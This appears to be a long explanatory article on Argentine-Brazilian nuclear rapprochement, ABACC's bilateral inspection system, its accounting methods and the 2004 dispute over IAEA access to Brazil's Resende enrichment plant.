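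Argentine foreign ministry officials set out a plan on 13 May 1985, in a memo preparing for a meeting of the two countries' foreign ministers (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Memorandum from the Argentine General Directorate for Nuclear Affairs and Disarmament*, 1985). They rejected the IAEA's model outright, arguing that regular inspections would force each side to hand over commercially valuable design information and would waste money on monitoring material that was useless for weapons. Instead, they proposed a joint declaration of peaceful purpose, periodic meetings at which each side would describe its nuclear activities, and a promise to report new plants and important changes to old ones. Each side could visit the other's plants only after the two had agreed on the conditions case by case.

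The May plan would have let Argentines see a Brazilian plant only with Brazil's consent, and would have given them no right to measure anything there. Later accounts often overstate it as a proposal for mutual inspection. By November the Argentines had gone somewhat further. Their draft for the presidents' first meeting included a "mutual guarantee system", and their delegation argued that it was technically possible to control plutonium and enriched uranium in particular. They added that the system would still allow nuclear propulsion, which mattered to a country whose navy wanted a nuclear submarine.

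Brazil's foreign minister, Olavo Setúbal, had prepared an alternative. In his *Memorandum from Foreign Minister Olavo Setúbal to President Sarney* (October 1985), he recommended a joint statement of peaceful purpose and a working group of diplomats and technicians from both countries. He wanted the statement worded carefully so that it would not look like a concession to foreign pressure for control over the two independent programmes. This mattered especially, he wrote, because Argentina was ahead and Brazil needed the chance to catch up.

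The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum to President Sarney, 'Brazil-Argentina. Cooperation on Nuclear Affairs.'* (1985) gives the Brazilian account of the two delegations' meeting on 12 November. The Brazilians told the Argentines that the arguments for a guarantee system were valid, but that announcing one might bring more pressure on both countries and leave them less room to manoeuvre. They proposed the working group instead. The memorandum also gave Sarney a reason that does not appear in its summary of what the Argentines heard. The foreign ministry, the National Security Council and the nuclear commission had informally agreed that such a system was possibly premature, and that its effect on Brazil's "relative parity" with Argentina needed careful study. Brazil also had more to reveal, since Argentina had already announced Pilcaniyeu while the Brazilian Navy's centrifuge work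 was still secret.

Suspicion had not disappeared either. In September, after the press quoted Brazil's army minister as favouring a bomb, the Argentine ambassador had asked to see Setúbal. In October a Brazilian military aircraft on its way to Chile left its route and flew over Pilcaniyeu twice.

Alfonsín and Sarney met at the end of November at Foz do Iguaçu, close to the Itaipu dam. Alfonsín volunteered to visit the dam with Sarney, and his adviser Adolfo Saracho later said this was meant to show that Argentina considered the quarrel closed. On 30 November the presidents signed a Joint Declaration on Nuclear Policy that committed both programmes to peaceful purposes and set up the working group. Argentina did not get its guarantee system, but it now had a standing forum in which to raise the subject again. In January both countries' ambassadors sent the text of the declaration to the UN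 secretary-general (United Nations, *Letter dated 22 January 1986 from the Permanent Representatives*, 1986).

Argentina tried again in 1986 with a more ambitious plan, reviving the old German name SUDATOM. This time the regional organisation was meant to carry out mutual inspections that would allow both countries to drop their reservations about Tlatelolco. The proposal did not settle whether the inspections would be regular or occasional, or whether the national nuclear commissions would remain. Sarney, who had not won a popular election and depended on the military's goodwill, left any formal system to his successor.

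### What the presidents saw

Relations could easily have soured that August, when the press revealed the Cachimbo shafts. The Brazilian government quickly gave Argentina an informal paper that described them as storage for nuclear waste. Alfonsín's government asked for no further explanation, though some Argentines may have suspected that the shafts might one day be used for nuclear tests. Alfonsín responded by inviting Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, the plant that worried Brazil most.

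Sarney went in July 1987. Two months later he returned Argentina's courtesy of 1983 by sending his adviser Rubens Ricupero to Buenos Aires with a personal letter, which told Alfonsín that Brazil could enrich uranium before the news became public. The head of Brazil's nuclear commission, Rex Nazareth, advised against opening a Brazilian plant in return because he expected the pressure for openness to grow once visits began. Sarney ignored his advice, and Alfonsín toured the centrifuge centre at Aramar in April 1988. That November the two presidents visited the unfinished reprocessing plant at Ezeiza together.

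| Date | Plant | What the host had kept from inspectors | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1987 | Pilcaniyeu, Argentina | Enrichment by gaseous diffusion | The Viedma declaration, and an invitation to Alfonsín |
| April 1988 | Aramar, Brazil | Enrichment by centrifuge | The Iperó declaration, which made the working group a permanent committee that met every 120 days |
| November 1988 | Ezeiza, Argentina | Reprocessing | The Ezeiza declaration, and a treaty on economic integration |

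The tours that Bandarra classes as "ad hoc inspections" verified less than that label suggests. On a visit, the host chooses the building and the day, and the guests leave with only an impression, whereas an inspector takes measurements, checks them against the operator's declaration and comes back to measure again. Sarney could see that Pilcaniyeu existed, roughly how big it was and that Argentina was willing to show it. He could not have noticed ten kilograms of missing enriched uranium, because nobody had told him how much there should be. Brazil had probably learned more about what the plant could produce from the embassy's study of its power supply.

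The visits also let both presidents show their own armed forces and scientists that foreigners could enter the most secret plants without disaster. Technicians from each country then visited the other's laboratories. Brazil had already invited Argentine specialists to a navy-run institute in São Paulo at the end of 1986.

In July 1986 the two governments promised to report nuclear accidents and help each other deal with them. This agreement was tested in September 1987, when scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open a radiation source from an abandoned clinic. Four people died. Argentina sent two of its best specialists in the effects of radiation and an expert on radioactive waste. Roberto Ornstein, who ran the CNEA's international affairs, later played this down, saying Argentina was only doing what it had promised.

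### The decision to measure

Both countries elected new presidents in 1989, and foreign observers worried that they would undo the cooperation. Instead, Carlos Menem in Argentina and Fernando Collor in Brazil took it much further than their predecessors had. Collor appointed José Luiz de Santana Carvalho to run Brazil's nuclear commission and dismantle the military's parallel programme. Carvalho later wrote that the commission's sensitive files on weapons work vanished the night before he took over. Nobody else seems to have confirmed this, but if it is true, it shows a weakness in any system that starts from a state's own records. In September 1990, the same month he visited Cachimbo, Collor told the United Nations that Brazil renounced peaceful nuclear explosions.

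Meanwhile, diplomats and safeguards experts from the two countries were working out how to inspect, building on the working group discussions that had begun at Foz do Iguaçu. Several of the experts already knew each other from training courses, and the US government had supported, and sometimes paid for, joint training in nuclear accounting. Their first decision, according to Bandarra, was to create a single system of accounting and control for both countries, the Common System (SCCC), which they spent about a year drafting. It made sense to start there, because an Argentine can check a Brazilian plant's books only if both countries count the same things in the same way, and until then each had kept its own accounts.

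The original plan was for Brazil's commission to inspect Argentine plants and the CNEA to inspect Brazilian ones. During 1990 the negotiators saw that if an Argentine official found a discrepancy in Brazil, one government would in effect be accusing the other, and a paperwork error could become a diplomatic crisis. They therefore wanted an independent body to handle such findings, but not a second Euratom that would take over from the national commissions. The commissions stayed and supplied the inspectors.

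The independent body was also meant to stand between the two countries and the IAEA. Bernardino Campos, a former Brazilian naval officer, compared it to cotton packed between two crystals to keep them from damaging each other. Brazilians who feared that international inspectors would steal industrial secrets found this arrangement easier to accept.

The change from visits to inspections became official in November 1990, when Collor and Menem met at Foz do Iguaçu and signed a declaration on a common nuclear policy. According to the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*, they adopted the common accounting system with reciprocal inspections, agreed to negotiate a safeguards agreement with the IAEA based on it, and committed to bring Tlatelolco fully into force for both countries. Five years earlier, Argentina had made a proposal that rejected regular inspections, and Brazil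 had found even that premature. Now both agreed to let the other's inspectors regularly measure material in every plant, including the ones that had been secret.

Accounts differ on when they decided to create the agency. Mallea and colleagues say it was part of the November declaration. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian safeguards expert who later became ABACC's secretary, remembers the presidents announcing it at their meeting, which he places in December. He says the announcement surprised the scientists, who were drafting the accounting rules without knowing who would apply them. The Wilson Center's account mentions the agency only in connection with the treaty of the following July.

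### The treaties, 1991–1998

Collor and Menem signed the Bilateral Agreement, which created ABACC, in July 1991, and it came into force in December. That same month the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which placed all the two countries' nuclear material under international safeguards as well. ABACC was one day old when its first secretary, the Argentine Jorge Coll, signed for it. Marzo recalls that IAEA inspectors doubted whether ABACC could do technical verification at all, and that persuading them took three years.

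Brazil and Argentina became full members of the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1994. Brazil had ratified it long before, but without waiving the conditions that kept it from taking effect there, and Argentina had never ratified it. Both had disliked a clause that let other members demand special inspections, because they thought such demands could themselves cause conflicts.

The two countries accepted mutual inspection before they joined the NPT. Bandarra presents ABACC as a way for them to become credible partners in the non-proliferation system while still rejecting a treaty they considered discriminatory. That describes their position in 1991 well, but Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil followed in 1998, thirty years after the treaty opened for signature. By then, Argentine inspectors had been checking Brazil's plants for several years.

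## How does the bilateral inspection system work?

Argentine and Brazilian inspectors work under the Bilateral Agreement, a short treaty printed in English translation in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (2000). It has 22 articles and a two-page annex that sets out how ABACC accounts for nuclear material.

### What the two countries promised

In Article I, both countries agree to use the nuclear material and plants under their control only for peaceful purposes. They may not test, use, make, acquire, receive, store, deploy or possess nuclear weapons, so neither can host another country's weapons. They also agree not to encourage or take part in any of these activities, and to prevent them on their own territory.

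For two decades, both governments had claimed a right to "peaceful nuclear explosions". The same article bans all nuclear explosive devices, on the ground that nobody can currently tell a peaceful one from a weapon. The ban lasts "for as long as this technical limitation remains". That wording let both governments give up the devices without admitting that their claim had been wrong in principle. In practice the ban is permanent, because a peaceful device and a weapon are physically the same.

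Under the treaty, both countries keep the right to research, produce and use nuclear energy, to protect their industrial secrets, and to use nuclear propulsion, including in submarines. The treaty does not limit how far they may enrich uranium, how many centrifuges they may install, or how much plutonium they may separate and store. Brazil could build a large enrichment plant and still comply as long as ABACC could account for the uranium in it. The treaty therefore makes cheating easier to detect but does not lengthen either country's breakout time.

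Article IV gives ABACC control over all nuclear material in all nuclear activities, wherever either country has jurisdiction. These full safeguards cover the plants that both countries had built themselves and kept closed to the IAEA. Brazil and Argentina have the same duties under the agreement, whereas the NPT gives nuclear-armed states different duties from other members.

### Disputes, breaches and leaving

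The two foreign ministries settle disagreements about what the treaty means "through the diplomatic channel", with no court, arbitrator or deadline. If ABACC finds an anomaly in one country, it informs that country's government, which must correct it.

Under Article XIX, if one country commits a serious breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it, and must then notify the secretaries-general of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The treaty does not define "serious" or name anyone to judge, so the other country decides for itself.

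Ending the treaty would be a strange response to a violation, because if Argentina did so after discovering that Brazil was diverting uranium, Argentine inspectors would lose access to Brazilian plants just when Argentina most needed it. Partial suspension would be milder. Either step requires notifying the secretaries-general of the United Nations and the Organization of American States, which would make the accusation known abroad. But the treaty protects each country mainly by helping it detect a violation. The injured country's diplomats and, in the worst case, its armed forces would have to handle the response.

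Either country may also leave without giving a reason, and its withdrawal takes effect six months after the other receives a diplomatic note. NPT members have to give only three months' notice, but they must state the extraordinary events that prompted their withdrawal. By the IAEA's estimates, a state needs far less than six months to turn separated plutonium into weapon components, but may need more than six months if it starts from low-enriched uranium. A country that left openly would therefore give its neighbour a useful warning only if it had no stock of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

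### Who runs ABACC

ABACC has a Commission of four members, two from each country, so neither country can outvote the other. The treaty provides no casting vote and lets the Commission write its own rules. The Commission approves procedures, appoints the professional staff, supervises their work and draws up the list of qualified inspectors.

The Commission must inform both governments when either breaks the treaty. If inspectors found something serious, the accused government might instruct its two members to hold up the finding. Hiding the facts would be harder, because the secretariat must report any discrepancy in either country's records to the Commission at once. The other country's members would hear of it even if the four could not agree on what it meant. Article XIX does not require the injured country to wait for a finding by the Commission before acting.

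The secretariat does the daily work from Rio de Janeiro. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024*, it consists of six Argentines and six Brazilians, plus eleven administrative and support staff. The highest-ranking Argentine and the highest-ranking Brazilian alternate each year as secretary and deputy. Because the headquarters are in Brazil, the treaty gave Argentina the first turn as secretary.

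Both countries pay for ABACC. The treaty requires them to do so "on an equitable basis", which does not necessarily mean half each. ABACC says the two countries must also guarantee its institutional independence, but either could weaken the agency by falling behind on its payments, and inspections would then suffer in both countries.

The two countries' own nuclear regulators still oversee their national plants and send ABACC its reports. ABACC checks their work from outside.

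### Inspectors who work across the border

Each government proposes candidates to inspect the other country's sites, and the Commission chooses from them. In 2024 the list contained 47 Argentines and 53 Brazilians, and the secretariat called on 28 of the Argentines and 27 of the Brazilians.

Inspection is almost entirely part-time work. The inspectors keep their jobs in the two countries' nuclear industries and come to ABACC for single missions. In 2024 they worked 543 inspector-days, or about ten days for each person called. Brazilian sites took up 387 of those days and Argentine sites 156. Because each country's inspectors visit the other's sites, Argentine inspectors averaged about fourteen days each and Brazilians about six.

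ABACC argues that people from the industry make more effective inspectors. This is plausible, because someone who works in a fuel factory knows where powder collects in filters and pipes, how large a loss is normal, and which excuses an operator would invent. Using them also means ABACC does not have to employ a hundred full-time inspectors for an amount of fieldwork that three people could do in a year.

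The arrangement also reassures the neighbouring government in a way that a foreign agency's certificate might not. Inspectors may not reveal confidential information about the plants they visit, even after they leave ABACC, so an Argentine inspector cannot describe a Brazilian centrifuge to his own ministry. But the ministry knows that Argentine specialists have been inside the plant and would have recognised a serious problem.

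This arrangement makes the inspectors less independent. During a mission they answer only to the secretariat, but afterwards they return to employers whose own plants the other country inspects, and their careers may depend on the goodwill of the government that nominated them. An Argentine who wrote a harsh report about a Brazilian factory might expect a harsh report about his own. Inspectors from both countries also have an interest in protecting the reputation of nuclear power in the region. The confidentiality rule has a similar weakness, since each country punishes its own nationals for breaking it. If a Brazilian inspector passed an Argentine design to a Brazilian company, Brazil would have to prosecute him for a crime that had helped Brazilian industry.

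Under the crossed rule, nobody inspects their own country, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. The rule also limits how far mutual leniency could go. Both sides might gain from overlooking untidy records, but an Argentine inspector who overlooked missing enriched uranium in Brazil would be endangering Argentina. The rule would not stop the two governments from working together to hide something from the rest of the world. The IAEA's inspectors, who reach separate conclusions, have to guard against that.

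### The Common System

ABACC's rulebook is the Common System of Accounting and Control (SCCC), called the "Joint System" in the UN translation. Its stated aim is to verify, "with a reasonable degree of certainty", that nobody diverts nuclear material to explosives.

Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues explain in *30 years of ABACC* that the Common System has several layers. The annex to the treaty holds the basic guidelines, which the two countries can change only by amending the treaty. Below it are the General Procedures, which the Commission can update, with rules for operators' records, measuring systems, reports on transfers and the scope of inspections. Each plant then has an Application Manual that specifies how these rules apply there. The experts wrote a first version of the system in 1990 to match the partial safeguards both countries then had, and rewrote it when the two governments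 decided to accept full IAEA safeguards.

Control begins when a country produces or imports nuclear material pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Uranium ore, and the crude concentrate that mills extract from it, therefore stay outside. Control ends when the material leaves both countries, goes to a non-nuclear use, or becomes so diluted that nobody could practically recover it. (Submarine fuel is a special case, because ABACC suspends inspections while the fuel is in use.)

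How closely ABACC watches a plant depends mainly on the material it contains. The factors listed in the annex are the type of material, the time a state would need to convert it for a weapon, the amount in stock and passing through, the kind of plant, the plant's importance compared with others, and whether inspectors can use seals and cameras.

### One fuel factory through a year

A hypothetical factory in Brazil receives uranium powder enriched to 4%, presses it into pellets and seals them in metal tubes to make reactor fuel. ABACC's work there starts before any uranium arrives. The operator declares the plant's design in a form called the Technical Questionnaire. ABACC's inspectors, who in this case are Argentine, compare the answers with the actual plant. They come back later to check that nobody has added a door, a pipe or a production line without declaring it. ABACC made 61 of these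 design visits in the two countries in 2024.

The plant has one or more accounting areas, and from the first delivery on, the operator must record all uranium that enters or leaves each one. Brazil's nuclear authority turns these records into reports for ABACC, which received 579 accounting reports from the two countries in 2024.

Before an inspection, the Argentine inspectors go to ABACC's headquarters, where the operations staff tell them which areas to visit and which questions from earlier inspections are still open. The accounting staff give them the stock figure confirmed at the last inspection and the changes reported since. The inspectors and staff agree on a sampling plan. The inspectors then collect their seals, sample flasks and measuring instruments and travel to the factory.

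ABACC's inspectors audit a facility's books, check the containers and take samples, much as IAEA inspectors do. They also test the operator's own scales and instruments. Laboratories in Argentina and Brazil measure how much uranium each sample contains and how much of that is uranium-235. Weighing alone would not reveal that someone had replaced uranium powder enriched to 4% with natural uranium of the same weight. Radiation readings can often detect the swap, and laboratory analysis measures the enrichment precisely. In 2024 the inspectors took 1,581 radiation and other non-destructive measurements. They also collected 49 samples of nuclear material and 56 environmental samples, which laboratories search for traces of uranium.

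Before leaving, the inspectors check and replace seals and review the camera recordings. Some of the year's other inspections come at short notice or unannounced, so an operator who wanted to cheat would have to keep both the plant and its records ready for inspectors every day.

The main inspection each year is a full stocktake, in which the operator lists all the nuclear material in the factory, including scrap and powder still in the machines, and the inspectors verify the list. ABACC oversees about 75 sites and carried out 48 of these verifications in 2024, so many smaller laboratories and stores did not have one that year.

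After each visit, the inspectors write a report giving their judgement of whether the checks were adequate, what remains unexplained and what should happen next. Marzo and colleagues consider this stage fundamental because the inspectors are not permanent staff. The next team may be different people, so the report has to contain everything they will need. Officials at headquarters then evaluate the results again and send their conclusions to the national authority. They follow up discrepancies immediately, and more urgently where the material is more sensitive. An unresolved discrepancy can become an anomaly, which the secretariat must report to the Commission.

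At the end of the year, the secretariat reaches a conclusion about each country as a whole. In the foreword to ABACC's annual report for 2024, Secretary Marco Marzo writes that the secretariat concluded that both countries had complied with all the terms of the Bilateral Agreement. The wording in the summary, that the secretariat found "no evidence of non-compliance", is more accurate because the inspectors measure only part of the material.

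### Closing the balance

The stocktake lets ABACC calculate the factory's material balance, which is the opening stock plus what arrived, minus what left and what remains. The balance would be zero if the measurements were perfect and nobody made a mistake or stole anything.

Suppose the factory starts the year with 2,000 kg of uranium. It receives 10,000 kg, ships 9,900 kg, and has 2,080 kg left at the stocktake. The calculation is:

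2,000 + 10,000 − 9,900 − 2,080 = 20 kg

Twenty kilograms of uranium are unaccounted for. At 4% enrichment, they contain 0.8 kg of uranium-235, about 1% of the 75 kg that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity for low-enriched uranium.

The missing 20 kg may be only measurement error. If the total error in measuring what passes through the factory has a standard deviation (a measure of typical scatter) of 0.2%, that is 20 kg on a throughput of 10,000 kg. A factory that had diverted nothing would then show a shortfall or surplus of at least 20 kg in about one year out of three.

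A theft large enough to matter would stand out. To obtain 75 kg of uranium-235 from this factory, a thief would have to remove 1,875 kg of uranium, which is nine-tenths of the closing stock and more than ninety times the typical error.

The same method fails at a hundred times the throughput. A factory that handles 1,000 tonnes of uranium a year, enough to refuel several dozen large reactors, still has a measurement error of 0.2%. But that error is now 2,000 kg of uranium, which contains 80 kg of uranium-235, more than a significant quantity. Someone could take enough material for a weapon, and the balance would look the same as in a year when nothing was taken.

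Accounting becomes inadequate well before this point. The IAEA plans for a 90% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm, which requires the missing amount to be almost three times the typical error. With a 0.2% error and 4% enrichment, a yearly balance can meet that standard only up to a throughput of about 320 tonnes.

If a scale is sometimes a little high and sometimes a little low, the errors mostly cancel out. Suppose the 10,000 kg arrive in 500 drums of 20 kg each, and each weighing is off by a random 0.2%. The error on the whole delivery is then typically less than 1 kg. But if the scale always reads 0.2% too high, the error grows with every drum and reaches 20 kg. This shared error is more dangerous because weighing more drums does not reduce it. For this reason, the annex requires operators to estimate the inaccuracy of their measurements, and the inspectors test the scales.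 The annex also requires a procedure for comparing the sender's and receiver's measurements of a shipment, because two different scales are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

Closing the balance every month would help detect a sudden theft. In a 1,000-tonne factory, the typical error for one month would be under 7 kg of uranium-235, so the loss of 75 kg at once would be obvious. But a thief could still take a little over 6 kg each month and stay within the error. Adding up the twelve months would not reveal the theft if the scales had the same bias all year. The factory would also have to stop production every month to count its stock.

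Even precise accounting can miss fraud, because a balance shows only whether the figures agree with one another. If the operator hides 1,000 kg and records it as shipped, the balance still comes to zero. Somebody would discover the fraud only by checking with the supposed customer or noticing that no lorry left.

### Why seals and cameras are needed

Seals and cameras do not depend on weighing uranium accurately. An inspector can count a thousand sealed drums to check that none is missing, even if the weight of each is off by 0.2%. A camera over the loading bay shows whether a shipment listed in the books took place. It also records what happens between visits. With only a yearly balance, a theft in January could go unnoticed until the following winter.

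Inspectors at power reactors can rely mostly on counting, because the fuel consists of separate assemblies with serial numbers. Measurement error is worst where uranium is loose, as powder, liquid or gas, as in enrichment, conversion and fuel fabrication plants. Only 16 of ABACC's 75 sites at the end of 2024 were plants of these kinds. Neither Brazil nor Argentina needs anything close to 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year, so their present industries are too small to produce the largest errors in the example.

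Seals and cameras have limits. Inspectors cannot seal powder that is moving through a machine, so they still need the balance for material in process. Cameras do not measure material, and if one fails, inspectors cannot be sure what happened in the room while it was off and may have to measure everything there again. To shorten such gaps, ABACC and IAEA equipment at some sites signals to headquarters whether it is working. In 2024 ABACC applied 1,265 seals and owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. It shares much of this equipment with the IAEA to avoid duplicating work.

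### How much inspection this takes

ABACC's annual report gives the following figures for 2024.

| | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites under control at the end of the year | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Full stocktakes verified | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| All inspections | 52 | 60 | 112 |
| Design visits | 39 | 22 | 61 |
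| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 | 543 |

The report's summary counts 76 sites instead of 75. Brazil has half as many sites as Argentina but took up more than 70% of the inspector-days in 2024. Much of the difference came from the Angra 2 power station, which moved spent fuel from the reactor site's existing storage into a new dry store between April and September. ABACC's inspectors had to be there almost continuously because fuel in transit is harder to keep under seal. The report gives the resulting rise in total effort over 2023 as nearly 40% in one passage and 60% in another. Because 2024 was an unusual year, it doesn't show that Brazil always gets more than twice as much inspection effort as Argentina.

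For 2025, ABACC's website lists 119 inspections at 75 facilities, 98 inspectors, and 45 installed cameras. It also counts 4,780 significant quantities of nuclear material in the two countries, up from 4,655 a year earlier. This total includes low-enriched uranium and plutonium still in spent fuel, so it doesn't measure how many bombs the countries could quickly build.

In ABACC's first thirty years, the uranium under its control tripled and the plutonium grew fivefold, while the number of officers stayed the same, according to Marzo and colleagues, who all worked for the agency. ABACC has kept up partly by relying more on cameras and on instruments that take measurements without an inspector present. It also depends on the two governments to release enough specialists from their regular jobs. In 2024 it held six training courses and workshops for 51 of these specialists.

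## How are enrichment plants checked when the machines are kept from view?

Under the Quadripartite Agreement, the IAEA sends its own inspectors to the same plants as ABACC, so other countries do not have to trust two neighbours who might cover for each other. In 2004, ten years after the agreement came into force, Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant it was preparing to start at Resende.

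### Two inspectorates, two conclusions

The agreement (Centre for International Law, *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991) builds on the Common System. According to the preamble, the two countries voluntarily asked the IAEA to apply its safeguards and to take the Common System into account. The IAEA has the same coverage there as in countries with comprehensive agreements. Its involvement also had commercial value. According to Squassoni and Fite, in *Brazil as Litmus Test*, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear technology, has required full safeguards from its customers since 1995, as American law already did.

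ABACC sends the IAEA the changes in stock every month, along with its own inspection reports. The IAEA must make "independent measurements and observations" to verify these findings.

A protocol to the agreement requires the IAEA and ABACC to reach their own conclusions while avoiding unnecessary duplication. These aims conflict, because measuring everything separately would waste money and hold up the plants, but the IAEA's conclusion would add nothing if it simply copied ABACC's figures. The protocol therefore has the agencies gather much of the evidence together and judge it separately. When both need samples, for example, their inspectors take them together from the same randomly chosen containers.

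How much the IAEA inspects depends partly on how well ABACC works. The criteria include how promptly ABACC reports and whether its figures agree with the IAEA's measurements, so if ABACC did careless work, the IAEA would have a reason to inspect more often.

The agreement also limits routine IAEA inspection. For an enrichment plant that stays at or below 5% uranium-235, the yearly maximum is 100 inspector-days plus 0.4 days for each "effective kilogram", which is the uranium's weight in kilograms times the square of its enrichment. A plant that made 10 tonnes of 4% uranium a year would handle 10,000 × 0.04² = 16 effective kilograms of product, so its maximum would be about 106 days. Above 5% the formula changes and the maximum is at least 450 days, so a country that keeps its enrichment low faces much less inspection.

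Under the Quadripartite Agreement, if the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons, its governing board may report the matter to the UN Security Council. Other disputes can go to five arbitrators, whose decisions are binding. The Bilateral Agreement has neither procedure. But the Quadripartite Agreement lasts only as long as both countries remain in the Bilateral Agreement. If either withdrew, the IAEA would lose this legal basis for its inspections, and the NPT would require both countries to negotiate a new one.

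The four parties supervise all this through a Liaison Committee. Officials from ABACC, the IAEA and both countries' nuclear authorities and foreign ministries review how the two agencies are working together, discuss new inspection methods and take up problems that a lower-level subcommittee could not settle. The committee takes political as well as technical decisions, according to ENULA (2025), a Spanish-language nuclear news site. If the IAEA thinks ABACC has stopped doing its share, the committee must meet as soon as possible and can propose changing the amount of inspection. ABACC reports that the committee held its 24th meeting in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026. The protocol calls for at least one meeting a year, or more than thirty by then, so the committee must have missed several years. It has met every year since 2023.

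### Shared cameras and surprise visits

The two agencies share cameras, seals and measuring instruments, an arrangement they call "joint use". They also audit operators' accounts together, using software ABACC developed for these audits. In 2024, ABACC carried out 95 accounting audits and ran two courses to train inspectors in the joint method. Its inspectors coordinate the joint inspections on site.

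An operator who fed false pictures to a jointly used camera would deceive both agencies at once, even if they judged the recording independently. Sharing equipment therefore makes tamper protection and inspectors' own measurements more important.

Surprise inspections are a further protection. The IAEA must normally give 24 hours' notice before a routine inspection of a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most other plants. Because operators might be able to reconfigure an enrichment plant within days, the agreement lets the IAEA make some routine inspections at larger plants without warning, choosing them by random sampling. Inspectors must still take account of the plant's operating schedule and tell the authorities the general periods in which to expect inspections.

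ABACC also lists "short notice random inspections", which it runs at conversion and fuel factories, and "short notice visual access", a quick look inside a plant. Most of its fully unannounced inspections in 2024 were in Brazil, which has three of the five enrichment sites in the two countries. According to Marzo (2025), ABACC has made more than 350 unannounced inspections out of over 3,500, most of them with the IAEA.

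### What Brazil hid at Resende

A centrifuge plant works with uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine that turns to gas when warmed. Pipes carry the gas through a chain of centrifuges, called a cascade, and each machine raises the share of uranium-235 a little. The uranium arrives in large cylinders and leaves in others, some holding the enriched product and some holding depleted uranium, known as tails.

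In 2000, the state company Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil hired the Brazilian Navy to build an enrichment plant at Resende with the Navy's own centrifuges. When IAEA inspectors arrived in April 2004, they found much of the equipment concealed. Brazilian officials did not deny it. According to the Arms Control Association, they argued that Brazil did not have to disclose every detail, and offered tests on the uranium entering and leaving the plant and on the surrounding area.

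Brazilian officials said they were protecting an industrial advantage. MercoPress' *Nuclear plant inspectors in Brazil* (2004) quotes the minister for science and technology, Eduardo Campos, as claiming that an electromagnetic device made the centrifuges 30% more efficient and that Brazil had spent over a billion dollars developing its enrichment technology. Squassoni and Fite describe the device as a second magnetic bearing, where other designs had one. A centrifuge rotor turns so fast that its bearings largely determine how well it runs and how long it lasts, so a competitor's engineer might learn something useful from seeing them.

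At other centrifuge plants, the IAEA's practice was to enter the machine hall within about two hours of asking, because a longer delay could let an operator undo a forbidden arrangement of the pipes. Brazil also feared that two hours would not be enough to cover the sensitive parts before foreign inspectors came in, so it put permanent panels about two metres high around the machines.

Some foreign critics suspected Brazil of hiding where its centrifuges came from, and the Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argued that this was the more likely reason for the secrecy. Its main evidence concerned Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco, the European enrichment consortium. Brazil arrested him in 1996, when Germany wanted him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, and the article pointed to evidence that he had helped Brazil as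 well. Campos insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. The suspicion was reasonable but remained unproven, and even stolen designs would not show that Brazil meant to make weapon-grade uranium.

Both sides could find support in the Quadripartite Agreement. Routine inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" in a plant, and the IAEA must choose its measuring points at sensitive sites with technological secrets in mind. A state may ask the IAEA to study sensitive design documents on site instead of receiving copies. But the IAEA must also be able to do its job, and the agreement did not settle whether it could with the machines covered, so the parties had to work that out for each plant.

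Brazil also had a precedent. Odair Gonçalves, head of Brazil's nuclear commission, told TerraDaily that the pilot plant at Aramar had the same panels and that inspectors had accepted them. The IAEA could answer that a commercial plant would have far more machines and so a much shorter breakout time. Squassoni and Fite mention estimates that Resende could make enough highly enriched uranium for six bombs a year, which Brazil vigorously denied.

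### What the inspectors needed to find out

To find out whether somebody is making bomb material, an inspector needs to know whether all the declared uranium is still there, how far the plant has enriched it, and whether any undeclared uranium has gone through the machines. Knowing the design of a bearing is almost no help with this.

Measurements at the entrance and exit can settle much of this. Suppose a plant takes in 9,000 kg of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and turns it into 1,000 kg of product at 4% and 8,000 kg of tails at 0.3%:

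uranium-235 in: 9,000 × 0.00711 = 64 kg

uranium-235 out: 1,000 × 0.04 + 8,000 × 0.003 = 40 + 24 = 64 kg

If the operator had secretly removed 25 kg of uranium-235, only 39 kg would come out and the theft would be obvious. Measurement error would not hide it, because with the same 0.2% error as in the fuel factory, the uncertainty is about 0.13 kg. Even in a plant a hundred times larger, it would be about 13 kg, well below a significant quantity.

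This check fails if uranium enters by another route. A bomb's worth of material is 28 kg of uranium at 90%, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Making it would take about 6,000 kg of natural uranium, again assuming tails of 0.3%. If that uranium came in as gas through a hidden connection and the product and tails went out through others, the declared cylinders would still balance, with 64 kg in and 64 kg out.

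The IAEA wanted to see inside the centrifuge hall. Its spokeswoman, Melissa Fleming, said it needed visual access to the centrifuges to be "absolutely sure" that nobody could divert anything from the plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection* (2004). The IAEA made similar requests elsewhere. Inspectors who see the machines can check that no extra pipe runs to them and that nobody has joined cascades together to enrich further. But the evidence they need is mostly in the pipes and valves, which Brazil could show without showing the bearings, and this made a settlement possible.

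### The settlement

Brazil had a strong reason to settle because the dispute was delaying the plant's start. On 18 October 2004 it announced that inspectors could see the pipes and valves while panels hid the rest. Three IAEA experts went to Resende the next day. They were to check whether the plant matched the design information Brazil had sent before construction, and whether the restrictions would keep them from doing their work, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). IAEA inspectors returned in mid-November to verify the design.

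On 25 November Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, announced an agreement in principle. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reported that he said it would allow "credible inspections" while protecting what was commercially sensitive. The two sides had not yet agreed how often inspectors would visit or how many samples they would take.

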